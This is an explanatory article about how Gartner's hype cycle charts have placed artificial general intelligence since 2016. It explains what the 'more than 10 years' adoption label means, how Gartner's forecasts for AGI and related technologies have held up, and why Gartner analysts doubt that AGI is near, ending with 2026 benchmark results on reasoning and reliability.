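# Artificial general intelligence in Gartner's hype cycles

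## What does "more than 10 years" mean on a Gartner hype cycle?

Gartner, a research and advisory company, publishes yearly charts called hype cycles, which place technologies on a curve from first excitement to routine use. It also estimates how many years each technology will take to reach the mainstream. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, has appeared on these charts since 2017, usually with Gartner's longest estimate, "more than 10 years". Under Gartner's definitions, that label refers to the time until AGI reaches the mainstream, though some press coverage treats it as a forecast of when AGI will be invented.

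Gartner earns most of its money from contracts for research and advice. Its *2025 Annual Report* puts total revenue at $6.5 billion, with $5.1 billion of it from its Insights segment, which had 13,300 client enterprises at the end of the year. Heads of IT and their teams account for more than three quarters of the value of those contracts. Technology vendors are clients too, and Gartner advises them on which AI products to back and how to price them. Buyers and sellers of AI therefore both pay for the research, though Gartner says it produces its insights without influence from any third party.

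Gartner presents the charts as a way to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. A company willing to take risks may adopt early, a more moderate one will want a cost-benefit analysis first, and a cautious one can wait until others have shown that the technology is worthwhile. Hideaki Horiuchi, a Gartner analyst, recommends the charts to chief information officers for planning investments. For these readers, the useful date is when a technology becomes an ordinary purchase. The charts do not give the date of a laboratory breakthrough, which matters much less to them.

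### The curve

The hype cycle dates from 1995. According to David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies and of the chart, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted it from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to an IT department. The vertical axis shows expectations, and the horizontal axis shows time. The text accompanying the Chinese edition of the 2025 AI chart, Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), defines the horizontal axis more exactly as the proven value of the innovation over time. The earlier *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) called the axes visibility and maturity.

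A technology enters at the Innovation Trigger, when a breakthrough, demonstration or product launch attracts attention. Often nobody can buy a usable product yet. Publicity then carries the technology to the Peak of Inflated Expectations, where companies push it to its limits and fail more often than they succeed. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the press loses interest and suppliers go out of business unless they can satisfy their early customers. On the Slope of Enlightenment, second- and third-generation products appear and more companies learn what the technology is good for. The technology finally reaches the Plateau of Productivity, where users accept that the benefits are real and adoption starts to grow fast.

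A technology's position on the curve does not show how long it will take to reach the end. According to Linden and Fenn, analysts agree on a position by weighing hype and maturity together, and hype counts for more in the early part of the curve, where little is certain. Linden and Fenn judged speed separately. They distinguished "fast-track" technologies, which cross the whole curve in two to four years, from normal ones, which need five to eight, and "long-fuse" ones, which may need one or two decades. They classed artificial intelligence as long-fuse because public fascination with it far exceeded what it could do. They also called it a "phoenix", their word for a technology that keeps passing through enthusiasm and disappointment.

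Four entries in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* are on the first rise of the curve and have the highest rating for business benefit, but each has a different estimate of years to mainstream adoption. The full report is public because the software company VMware licensed a reprint.

| Entry on the 2024 AI chart | Years to mainstream adoption | Market penetration | Maturity |
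|---|---|---|---|
| Composite AI (several AI techniques combined) | Less than 2 | 20% to 50% | Early mainstream |
| Embodied AI (agents trained together with a physical or virtual body) | 2 to 5 | Less than 1% | Embryonic |
| First-principles AI (models with physical laws built in) | 5 to 10 | 5% to 20% | Emerging |
| Artificial general intelligence | More than 10 | Less than 1% | Embryonic |

Autonomous vehicles, meanwhile, had already reached the Slope of Enlightenment but still had five to ten years to go. A technology's position can also change while its time estimate stays the same. BigDATAwire reported that AGI moved backward along the curve but kept its old estimate on the 2025 Emerging Technologies chart, which shows a small selection of the fields Gartner follows.

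### The ratings beside the estimate

Each technology has an innovation profile, a one- to two-page entry that includes the ratings in the table. Market penetration is the share of the target audience that already uses the technology, given as a range. Maturity has seven levels: embryonic, emerging, adolescent, early mainstream, mature mainstream, legacy and obsolete. An embryonic technology exists only in laboratories and has no products.

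These scales fit AGI awkwardly. In the same profile, Gartner calls AGI hypothetical and puts its market penetration at less than 1%. Gartner also lists five sample vendors (Aigo, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI), although the embryonic level by definition has no vendors. Presumably these companies are working towards AGI.

Gartner analyst Pieter den Hamer wrote the profiles of both AGI and embodied AI, and gave them the same ratings for benefit, penetration and maturity. Both were laboratory technologies, but he estimated that embodied AI would spread within five years and that AGI would take more than ten. The other published ratings don't explain this difference, so it must come from his own judgment.

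Gartner combines the estimate with the benefit rating in a grid called the priority matrix. Its columns are the four adoption ranges (less than 2 years, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, and more than 10), and its rows are four levels of benefit. "Low" means a slight improvement that a company will struggle to turn into revenue or savings. "Moderate" means an incremental improvement that does produce revenue or savings, and "high" means a significant gain from new ways of running a process. "Transformational" technologies change how whole industries compete. On the 2024 AI chart, 13 of the 29 entries are transformational, a share that Gartner calls unusual. AGI is the only one of the 13 in the "more than 10 years" column. For a company deciding where to spend, this position amounts to advice to monitor AGI but budget for other technologies.

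### Where the count of years ends

The tables at the back of the 2024 report define years to mainstream adoption as the time an innovation needs to reach the Plateau of Productivity, which begins when approximately 20% of the target audience "has adopted or is adopting" the technology. In 2003, Linden and Fenn put that threshold at about 30%, so labels from different periods are not exactly equivalent.

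Besides the adoption percentage, Gartner expects accepted benefits and stable tools in their second or third generation, and these conditions seem to matter. Composite AI had already reached between 20% and 50% of its audience in 2024, but Gartner still placed it at the start of the curve. Digital Today (2026), citing the technology site The Register, reports that more than half of the target markets on Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI had adopted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Yet none of the 30 technologies on that chart had reached the plateau. A technology can evidently be very widely used and still be some way from "mainstream adoption" in Gartner's sense.

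A further difficulty is that the AGI profile does not specify the target audience. Gartner's clients are organisations, so the natural reading is a fifth of large organisations, but it could also mean a fifth of all companies or of all consumers, which would be different forecasts.

Gartner has a separate marker, "obsolete before plateau", for technologies that it expects never to reach the plateau. Gerard quotes a 2018 edition of Gartner's guide, which defines these as innovations that "will fail in the market or be overtaken by competing solutions". Analogue high-definition television, which lost out to digital, was an example in 2003. Gartner also says in a video about its AI chart that some technologies never leave the trough, while others become part of something else. Gerard thinks this concession is too small. He argues that recovery is built into the curve, although most new technologies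 fail.

The marker matters for AGI because den Hamer could have used it in 2024 and did not. Taken literally, "more than 10 years" is a forecast that AGI will one day be in mainstream use, but Gartner probably does not mean to commit itself to that. A later Gartner article for business leaders, *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, presents both the view that AGI is impossible and the view that it is coming, without choosing between them. The chart has no symbol for "perhaps never", so the top range probably covers that possibility too.

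### What the label leaves open

The label gives the time until a technology is widely used, which comes after its invention, and doesn't specify the gap between the two. If a laboratory builds an AGI in 2030 and the technology then takes five years to reach the plateau, the upper end of what Gartner now gives as the usual time for crossing the whole curve, mainstream adoption would come in 2035. That is eleven years after the 2024 chart, so the chart's label would have been correct. The gap could also be much shorter. Linden and Fenn's signs of a fast-track technology include strong vendors, ease of use and reliance on infrastructure that customers already have, and an AGI released as an upgrade to existing AI services would show all of them.

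Press reports tend to overlook that the number of years in the label refers to adoption, not invention. Fudzilla (2024), a technology news site, wrote that Gartner's "soothsayers" thought AGI was at least a decade away, if it ever happens. This misreads the label but is closer to Gartner's opinion, since den Hamer's profile says AGI is "unlikely to emerge in the near future". That statement is about invention, but it doesn't give a number of years.

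The top range, "more than 10 years", also differs from the others in having no upper limit. A forecast of "5 to 10 years" is wrong if the technology arrives too early or too late, but "more than 10 years" covers both eleven years and two hundred, so only an early arrival can refute it. For the AI chart of June 2024, that means AGI reaching the plateau before the middle of 2034. Each new edition counts the ten years from its own publication date.

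Gartner also gives no probability with the range, and its definitions don't specify how confident an analyst must be to choose it. Two analysts could both choose "more than 10 years" even if one put the chance of mainstream AGI within ten years at 2% and the other at 40%. That difference would matter to a company preparing for the risk.

### What Gartner means by AGI

The time to adoption depends on what counts as AGI, and Gartner has used two definitions. The 2024 profile describes AGI as the hypothetical intelligence of a machine that can "accomplish any intellectual task that a human ...". A second sentence attributes it to future autonomous systems that achieve their goals "at least as effectively as humans can" in many kinds of real or virtual environments.

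*5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* has a newer definition of AGI as the capability of a machine to "match or surpass the capabilities of humans across all cognitive tasks". Such a machine will also learn and adapt on its own to pursue preset or new goals in a wide range of "both physical and virtual environments".

Both definitions are very demanding because they cover every kind of intellectual work people can do. A system that outperformed every expert in mathematics, law and medicine would still fail both if it could not do one other kind. Neither definition specifies which humans the machine has to match, and matching a typical adult is very different from matching the best specialist in each field.

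The newer wording is somewhat stricter. To "accomplish" a task may mean only getting it done, whereas matching human capabilities implies doing it as well as people do. This change is partly one of emphasis, since the older text sets a similar standard in its second sentence with "at least as effectively". The larger addition is that a machine must keep acquiring skills by itself, whereas one built with every skill already in place could qualify under the 2024 wording. The newer text also replaces "real or virtual" environments with "both physical and virtual", which seems to rule out a system that works only through a screen.

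Gartner was still using both wordings in 2025. That year's AI chart, as summarised in Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), pairs the "match or surpass" wording with the label of more than ten years. Gartner's August webinar, *Hype vs Reality* (2025), still described AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The label stayed the same under both wordings, which suggests that the analysts did not think the difference was large enough to affect such a wide range.

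Gartner's own *Artificial General Intelligence Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) questions whether any such definition can settle the matter. It argues that calling a machine intelligent is more like calling a painting beautiful than measuring an engine's horsepower. Den Hamer's profile partly agrees, saying that claims about AGI are hard to validate while human intelligence itself is so poorly understood. If that is right, the share of organisations that have adopted AGI will be hard to measure, since they may not agree on whether the systems they have bought qualify.

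## Where has AGI stood on Gartner's charts, and how have such placements held up?

Gartner's estimate for AGI has barely changed in a decade. In 2016, its Emerging Technologies chart listed the idea, under another name, as more than 10 years from reaching the mainstream. Gartner gave AGI the same range on its 2025 AI chart. Ten years from the first estimate ended in August 2026, so at least that one can now be checked.

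### The Emerging Technologies chart

Gartner added "general-purpose machine intelligence" to the chart in August 2016. The futurist Mark van Rijmenam reported in The Digital Speaker's *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data* (2016) that Gartner placed it at the Innovation Trigger, more than 10 years from the plateau. Analytics India Magazine's *Gartner's Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies 2016* (2016) and BigDATAwire's *'Smart Machines' Top the Hype Cycle, Gartner Says* (2016) also list it among that year's new entries.

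Van Rijmenam added that general-purpose machine intelligence was another name for AGI. This is his own interpretation, but Gartner's press releases support it. Gartner (2016) predicted that "smart machine technologies" would be the most disruptive class of technologies of the next ten years because of computing power, data and deep neural networks. Gartner (2017) repeated the sentence almost word for word, replacing "smart machine" with "artificial intelligence". Gartner probably renamed general-purpose machine intelligence AGI as part of the same change in vocabulary.

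AGI appeared under its present name in that 2017 release, in a theme called "AI Everywhere". It was one of twelve technologies that Gartner advised companies to consider, along with machine learning, drones and smart robots. In 2018 the theme became "Democratized AI", and Gartner (2018) predicted that AI would be "virtually everywhere" within ten years. The analyst Mike Walker expected deep neural networks and virtual assistants to reach the mainstream in two to five years, but he did not comment on AGI. Gartner also said that year that humanity would begin its "transhuman" era over the next decade.

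AGI's placement from 2019 to 2023 is unconfirmed, and an absence would mean little. The chart holds roughly 25 to 35 technologies out of some 2,000, and Gartner sometimes leaves out important ones. Generative AI, for example, joined the chart in 2020, was still climbing in 2021 and was missing in 2022, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). It reappeared close to the peak in 2023, after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022.

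The August 2024 edition has 25 technologies. Gartner's press release (2024) sorts 22 of them into four themes, and AGI is not among them. AGI was probably one of the other three, because BigDATAwire's report on the 2025 chart compares AGI's position with an earlier one. In 2024, Fudzilla also relayed a warning that AGI was at least a decade away, which fits the chart's longest time range.

In its 2024 release, Gartner wrote that AI systems "that can perform any task a human can perform" were slowly beginning to move from science fiction to reality. This description is close to Gartner's own definition of AGI, which it had described as hypothetical in its AI chart two months earlier. But Gartner's examples are much narrower, and include humanoid working robots and machine customers, which are nonhuman buyers acting for people or organisations. Gartner's statement looks more like loose promotional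 writing than a new forecast.

In 2025, Gartner put AGI under the theme "hypermachinity", its word for the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform existing processes in speed, accuracy and consistency (Gartner, 2025). The theme also includes humanoid robots and embodied AI. The press release for that year's chart focuses on machine customers, AI agents, decision intelligence and programmable money, and does not mention AGI (Gartner, 2025).

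In both the 2024 and the 2025 release, Gartner wrote that the technologies on the chart could bring transformational benefits within two to 10 years. That is hard to reconcile with an entry placed more than 10 years from the mainstream. Early adopters can benefit from a technology before it spreads, but hardly from one that nobody has built. The phrase is probably a stock description of the chart. Gartner used a similar one, "five to 10 years", in 2016, when general-purpose machine intelligence, autonomous vehicles and smart dust (tiny wireless sensors) were all placed more than 10 years from the mainstream.

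A 2026 edition is harder to identify. Gartner's webinar *The Gartner 2026 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* was recorded in September 2025 and covers the 29 technologies on the 2025 chart (Gartner, 2025).

### The AI chart

AGI was on Gartner's AI chart by 2023. In *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023*, the Gartner analyst Jaffri (2023) named it as one of nine innovations that generative AI would fuel. He also observed that generative AI had revived the debate about whether AGI was achievable or had already arrived.

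On the 2024 chart, AGI was at the end of the first rise. Gartner groups the innovation profiles by phase, and AGI's is the last one before the group "At the Peak". Positions on this part of the curve depend largely on hype, so AGI had attracted almost as much hype as the technologies at the peak. It nevertheless had the longest range, which it shared only with quantum AI, the attempt to run AI algorithms on quantum computers.

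Gartner lists sample vendors for AGI, which it rates embryonic, but it also names eight for quantum AI, nine for embodied AI and ten for AI-ready data, all three of which have the same rating. AGI's list looks less strange in that context, although the other three, unlike AGI, already exist in some form.

Spotlight AR reports the same maturity and range for 2025. Gartner's (2026) public summary of the 2026 chart covers the control, security and cost of AI systems and does not mention AGI. The summary discusses only a few entries, so AGI may still be on the chart.

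| Year | Chart | AGI's phase | Years to mainstream adoption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Emerging Technologies (as general-purpose machine intelligence) | Innovation Trigger | More than 10 | The Digital Speaker |
| 2017 | Emerging Technologies | Not in the release's text | Not in the release's text | Gartner |
| 2018 | Emerging Technologies | Not in the release's text | Not in the release's text | Gartner |
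| 2019–2023 | Emerging Technologies | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |
| Before 2023 | AI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |
| 2023 | AI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Jaffri (presence only) |
| 2024 | AI | Innovation Trigger, near its end | More than 10 | Gartner |
| 2024 | Emerging Technologies | Not confirmed | Probably more than 10 | Fudzilla, BigDATAwire |
| 2025 | AI | Not confirmed | More than 10 | Spotlight AR |
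| 2025 | Emerging Technologies | Further back than before | Unchanged | BigDATAwire |
| 2026 | Both | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |

Gartner's unchanged range of "more than 10 years" doesn't show whether it has postponed its forecast for AGI. The earliest date that the range allows moved from 2026 to 2035 between the 2016 and 2025 editions, but an analyst who consistently expected mainstream AGI in 2040 could have chosen the same range every time. The range would also have stayed the same if ChatGPT and its successors had cut Gartner's private estimate from sixty years to fifteen.

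### How the 2016 forecast turned out

The 2016 label was correct by Gartner's standards. Gartner still rated AGI as embryonic on its 2025 AI chart, and even a fast-track technology needs at least two years to cross the curve, so AGI could hardly have gone from the laboratory to adoption by a fifth of its audience by August 2026.

This verdict depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI arrived with generative AI, the possibility Jaffri mentioned, the forecast looks wrong, because Digital Today reported adoption of foundation models already well past the plateau's threshold. Gartner's definition is much more demanding, and under it the open-ended label was also easy to get right.

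### Related technologies

Other entries provide a better test, because some had ranges that could prove too early or too late. The table shows where five technologies related to AGI stood on the 2024 AI chart. Autonomic systems manage themselves, learning and acting independently within a limited domain, and neuromorphic computing uses hardware modelled on the brain.

| Entry | Phase in 2024 | Years to mainstream adoption | Benefit |
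|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum AI | Innovation Trigger | More than 10 | Low |
| Autonomic systems | Innovation Trigger | 5 to 10 | Transformational |
| Neuromorphic computing | Late peak or trough | 5 to 10 | Transformational |
| Autonomous vehicles | Slope of Enlightenment | 5 to 10 | Transformational |
| Generative AI | Past the peak | 2 to 5 | Transformational |

In 2015, Gartner expected autonomous vehicles to reach mainstream adoption in five to 10 years, or between 2020 and 2025. Analytics India Magazine reported that Gartner lengthened the range to more than 10 years in 2016, although the technology was still near the peak. In 2024, Gartner expected them to need another five to 10 years, so 2029 at the earliest. Judged by this later estimate, the 2015 forecast was at least four years too optimistic and the 2016 correction was right. Gartner can evidently lengthen a forecast while excitement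 about a technology is still high.

Neuromorphic hardware has also been slow. It joined the Emerging Technologies chart in 2016, and eight years later Gartner still thought neuromorphic computing was five to 10 years from the mainstream, or at least 13 years from its first appearance. Smart dust did worse. BigDATAwire noted in 2016 that it had made no progress in a year and was still more than 10 years away. Gartner kept it on the list in 2017 and 2018, but it is not among the 22 technologies named in the 2024 release. An entry can keep the longest range for years and then be dropped without Gartner having to judge the forecast.

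The time ranges on the AI chart sometimes shorten. Spotlight AR reports that the range for first-principles AI went from 5–10 years in 2024 to 2–5 years in 2025. The maturity rating for autonomic systems rose from embryonic to emerging between 2023 and 2024, although their market penetration stayed below 1%. AGI's ratings did not change comparably between 2024 and 2025.

Generative AI's forecast is still open. APMdigest (2023) reported a range of two to five years on the 2023 Emerging Technologies chart, and that period ends in August 2028. Adoption has been fast, but the 2026 generative AI chart still had nothing on the plateau. The 2022 Emerging Technologies chart was a more serious miss, because a company relying on it alone would have had no warning of generative AI, which dominated the 2023 chart.

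### What a fair test would need

Some forecasts have clearly succeeded. In June 2024, Gartner put computer vision less than two years from mainstream adoption, and in 2025 computer vision left the AI chart as a mature technology. Analytics India Magazine calls Gartner's record remarkably accurate and cites tablet computers, which the 2005 chart placed five to 10 years from mainstream adoption. Apple launched the iPad in 2010, and tablets then spread quickly enough for the forecast to count as a success. But one well-chosen example can't establish a general record, and the same article describes Gartner's change of mind about autonomous vehicles.

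Counting successes and failures is difficult because most entries leave the charts for other reasons. Seven entries left the AI charts from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 Gartner split natural language processing into several technologies for another chart, moved deep learning to a more specialised chart and merged digital ethics into responsible AI. In 2024 it merged operational AI systems into AI engineering, dropped data labelling because it considered it more relevant elsewhere, and dropped AI teaching kits because they had no hype. Computer vision, which left in 2025, was the only entry removed because it had matured.

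The Emerging Technologies chart has the same problem. In 2015 Gartner put wearables and the Internet of Things five to 10 years from the plateau, and in 2016 both were gone from the chart. Analytics India Magazine could only guess whether they had succeeded or lost their buzz. A tally of Gartner's estimates would be flattering if it included only the technologies that stayed on the charts until the plateau, and unfair to Gartner if it counted every disappearance as a failure.

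Gartner defends its method as "a sound source of insight" for managing a technology's deployment, and says it selects entries for the Emerging Technologies chart by analysing internal and external data. Neither claim comes with a figure for how often the estimates have been right.

Gartner's timeline for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, may turn out to have been too slow. In June 2024, Gartner rated multiagent systems, in which several agents work together, as embryonic and five to 10 years from the mainstream. That August, it expected agents to develop through "a gradual process". A year later, Gartner (2025) named AI agents one of the two fastest-advancing technologies on the AI chart. By October 2026, according to Gartner, 17% of organisations had deployed them and more than 60% expected to do so within two years.

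The comparison is imperfect because a company can use a single agent without a multiagent system. Gartner also expects more than 40% of agentic AI projects to be canceled by the end of 2027. But if most of the companies carry out their plans, agents will be in wide use by late 2028, before the earliest date in the 2024 range for multiagent systems. Two years earlier, Gartner had given multiagent systems the same maturity and market penetration as AGI.

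## Why do Gartner's analysts doubt that AGI is near?

Gartner's fullest public explanation of its doubts is the AGI profile that Pieter den Hamer wrote for the 2024 AI chart. He argues that AI built on deep learning has weaknesses that making it larger will not fix, and that nobody understands intelligence well enough to validate a claim of AGI. His colleagues range from those who call the whole idea confused to those who discuss who will win the race to AGI. What den Hamer wrote about reasoning is now out of date because of developments since 2024, but his point about reliability has held up better.

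### The argument in the 2024 profile

In Gartner's 2024 report, den Hamer calls deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, "intrinsically probabilistic". He argues that this makes it hard to overcome the unreliability, lack of transparency and limited reasoning of current AI. A language model built with deep learning calculates how likely each possible next word is and picks from the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers, and a fluent answer can be false.

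He attributes recent progress largely to scaling (training bigger models on more data with more computing power). He doubts that more scaling will remove these weaknesses, let alone produce AGI, and thinks developers will have to add other methods. His examples include knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), causal AI (models of cause and effect rather than correlation), simulations, evolutionary algorithms and multiagent systems. He also expects AGI to need "innovations yet unknown", and nobody can predict when those will come.

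Den Hamer's other main argument is that claims about AGI are hard to validate. Scientists do not agree on what "intelligence" or "understanding" means, and they have not explained the human brain because it is so complex. He thinks that even if they agreed on a definition, engineers would probably need further inventions to build AGI.

Both arguments have gaps. A probabilistic system can still be reliable, since training can make errors on a given task very rare, and people are inconsistent too. Den Hamer gives no figures for how reliability changes with scale. His point about understanding intelligence also fits poorly with an analogy in the same profile, which notes that people once wanted to fly by imitating birds and that air travel is now a reality. Aircraft do not flap their wings, and their inventors did not need a complete theory of bird flight. Engineers might similarly build AGI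 without first explaining the brain.

Other researchers shared Den Hamer's doubts about the path to AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* covers a survey in which researchers complained that hype was steering their field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Gizmodo that he had included Gartner's hype cycle in the discussion because its "accuracy over so many fields" is a reason for caution. His appeal to accuracy is weak support, because Gartner publishes no success rate for its charts.

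The profile also describes a social obstacle. Den Hamer expects AGI to raise questions about the legal rights of machines, and he lists job losses and a new arms race among its risks. He thinks a serious backlash is possible and rules to control or ban AGI are likely soon. Such rules could slow adoption even after a laboratory built an AGI, so this obstacle fits the chart's label better than his technical doubts.

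### Anthropomorphism and the advice to clients

Den Hamer attributes part of the excitement about AGI to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in nonhuman things. ChatGPT sounded like a person, and similar systems passed higher-education exams. Complex AI systems also behave in ways that nobody explicitly programmed, which leads people to credit them with understanding. He notes that many philosophers and neuropsychologists think this goes too far or is highly uncertain.

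In FutureCIO's *Why Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) matters*, Chris Howard, Gartner's global chief of research, says the machines appear to think and empathise but are "prediction machines" that predict the order of words. That is a fair description of how language models produce text, but it doesn't settle what they can do. A machine has to get the mathematics right to reliably predict the next line of a correct proof. Anthropomorphism could lead people to overrate AI, but it isn't evidence that they do.

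Den Hamer advises clients to talk to stakeholders who either fear that AI will replace humanity or expect too much of current products, because both attitudes make it harder to use AI well. He also advises them to watch for breakthroughs that might signal AGI while continuing to use the AI they have. Because current AI already poses risks such as bias, he recommends preparing for regulation and setting up internal governance. A company that expected AGI in five years could follow all of this advice, but it would presumably also want a contingency plan, which den Hamer does not suggest.

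### What changed after 2023

Den Hamer had also written the AGI profile in Jaffri's 2023 report, and much of the text is the same. The differences are mostly in the obstacles he lists. In 2023 he wrote that chatbots had a "lack of reasoning or logic capabilities", but in 2024 he changed this to "limited reasoning capabilities". He also dropped hallucinations (confident false statements) from the list, though unreliability presumably covers them.

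He had also argued in 2023 that understanding human intelligence was necessary to design AGI, "or at least" to validate it. In 2024 he kept only the point about validation, which is easier to defend. He also dropped a passage conceding that AGI might come sooner if people settled for a "watered-down version" that matched humans at only a few tasks. That concession matters because some forecasts of early AGI may rest on looser definitions.

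His account of the vendors became more sceptical. In 2023 he simply listed companies researching AGI. A year later he wrote that vendors were "creating the impression that AGI lies within reach" while using definitions that varied greatly. The number of sample vendors also fell from nine to five.

Spotlight AR summarises the 2025 AGI entry as a warning that talk of the technology fuels both overly optimistic expectations and existential fears. It also raises the question of who will build and control increasingly powerful systems.

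### Other analysts' statements

In MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI?*, an interview about the 2023 chart, Kim Davis asked Afraz Jaffri whether Gartner was hedging its bets because AGI might be impossible. Jaffri answered "Yes", mentioned the "obsolete before plateau" marker and acknowledged the argument that AGI will never happen. At least in his reading, then, the longest range on the chart includes the possibility that AGI will never arrive.

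Jaffri said Gartner had nevertheless chosen "more than 10 years" because people interpret AGI in so many ways. This is an odd reason for a long estimate, since a loose interpretation would bring the date forward. He also thought AGI needed many more breakthroughs and was "further away than many people believe".

Philip Walsh makes a more philosophical objection. He has a PhD in philosophy, taught the subject before joining the company, and belongs to a group of analysts who work on AGI, according to Gartner. His August 2024 paper is "Maverick" research, Gartner's name for deliberately unconventional work. The paper compares intelligence to beauty. In Gartner's abstract, he argues that intelligence is inseparable from its "historical, cultural and social context", so benchmarks that treat it as a fixed, measurable property are mistaken. He also worries that people who accept narrow technical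 definitions will come to see their own minds in the same terms.

Walsh made the same argument in Gartner's webinar *How to Address Organizational Fears and Over-Expectations of AI* (2024), whose description dismisses the belief that machines can think as "missing the point". In the podcast episode *How Do We Construct Intelligence?* (2025), he argued that Silicon Valley's leaders are fundamentally confused about what intelligence is.

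Walsh may well be right about the word, but his argument is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. One belief he challenges is that machines will soon outperform humans in economically valuable work. Employers can measure that work by its cost, speed and quality whether or not anyone calls the machine intelligent, so a company could lose most of its business to AI before philosophers agree on the term.

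In 2025, Walsh presented two webinars with Soyeb Barot, Frank Buytendijk and Deepak Seth. Gartner wrote that "AGI does not exist" in its description of the May session, *The Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and called AGI "nonexistent" in the August description. In both, it advised viewers to focus on what AGI does to avoid endless debates about its nature. This advice is sensible, but it sets aside the question of what AGI is, which Walsh considers central.

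Dave Aron, another Gartner analyst, is much less dismissive. In *Wicked Intelligence Will Decide Who Wins the AGI Race*, Aron (2025) calls progress on "wicked problems" the true benchmark of progress toward AGI. Wicked problems have no clear boundaries and no single solution, such as those involving conflicting values. Aron means those beyond human cognitive abilities, which is a higher bar than matching humans. He also disagrees, at least implicitly, with Walsh, who doubts that any benchmark could measure intelligence objectively.

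Gartner's public statements in 2026 are mostly about whether companies can rely on AI. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reported that Daryl Plummer and Kristin Moyer told Gartner's IT Symposium in September that neither AI nor its main developers were ready for enterprise use. In October, Gartner (2026) wrote that concerns about generative AI had moved from the models' capability to the reliability of applications and the return on investment. This suggests that capability is no longer the main obstacle for Gartner's clients.

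### Five perspectives and a navigator

In *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, Gartner also describes five perspectives on AGI for its clients and suggests what people who hold each one should look for.

| Perspective | Main reason for holding it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is coming | Fast progress, heavy investment and hope of solving problems such as climate change | Improvements that exceed expectations, especially in composite and neurosymbolic AI |
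| AGI is impossible | Real intelligence needs a living body and is too complex to build | Hype fades, advances slow and attention moves to new approaches |
| AGI is unpredictable | Intelligence is subjective and could take nonhuman forms | No clear sign, since people may recognise AGI only in retrospect |
| AGI is irrelevant | Systems that solve hard problems in one field are more useful | New kinds of problems from general systems, or a timeline that keeps lengthening |
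| AGI is a vision | The goal inspires useful work even if nobody reaches it | AGI appears in the mission statements of many kinds of companies |

(Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.)

Some of these signs are more useful than others. A slowdown would fit the view that AGI is impossible, but also the view that it is merely difficult. Mission statements that include AGI show that companies like the idea, but companies would probably include it whether they saw it as a distant ideal or next year's product. The sign for "AGI is coming" is the most useful of the five because it concerns the technology itself, although Gartner does not specify whose expectations the improvements must exceed.

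The view that AGI is irrelevant has some support within Gartner. Fudzilla reported in August 2024 that the company had questioned whether AGI was worth researching at all. A lengthening timeline would be evidence for this view, but the chart's label is open-ended, so it would not show whether the timeline had lengthened.

A week after the August webinar, Gartner published *The AGI Claims Navigator* (2025), a tool for leaders who face conflicting forecasts. It rates the credibility of competing claims about AGI, turns the ratings into confidence ranges and links each range to planning actions. In principle, this provides the measure of confidence that the hype cycle lacks. Gartner reserves the full research for clients, so the public cannot compare the tool's confidence ranges with the hype cycle's estimate of "more than 10 years".

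### Reasoning and the limits of deep learning

The claim that current AI has limited reasoning capabilities was out of date by late 2026. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Few people would have expected this of the chatbots den Hamer described two years earlier.

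Mathematics is a special case because systems can learn from a long record of written work. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures a different ability, which is discovering the rules and goal of an unfamiliar, game-like environment by acting in it without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment when the test launched, while the leading models scored under 1%.

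Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. The best models are therefore still behind people on the standard setup, but at this pace the gap may soon close.

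Den Hamer could reply that he only doubted deep learning on its own, and that today's systems go beyond it. They still have neural networks at their core and generate text by probability. But developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and let them reason at length before answering, run programs and work in teams. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) describes large reasoning models as "rapidly emerging as viable options". Computer Weekly's *Gartner declares ‘agentic AI’ the next step function* (2026) reports Gartner's view that agents will overcome the limitations of standalone generative AI.

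The reply is partly fair. Den Hamer listed multiagent systems among the necessary additions. A language model that works with proof-checking software also resembles neurosymbolic AI, because the network proposes a step and a logic-based program verifies it. The 30-point difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the setup around a model can matter. But reinforcement learning and long reasoning are ways of training and running neural networks, so they count as deep learning in the usual sense. Knowledge graphs and causal AI have been much less prominent in this progress.

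The case that AGI is distant is weaker whether or not today's systems still count as deep learning. If they do, den Hamer was wrong about how well deep learning could reason. If they don't, he was right that deep learning needed additions, but developers found effective ones within two and a half years.

### Reliability, transparency and definition

Models' reliability has improved less than their reasoning. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

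Den Hamer's argument would predict this pattern. For comparison, a system that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. A business that runs the same process thousands of times a day would notice the difference.

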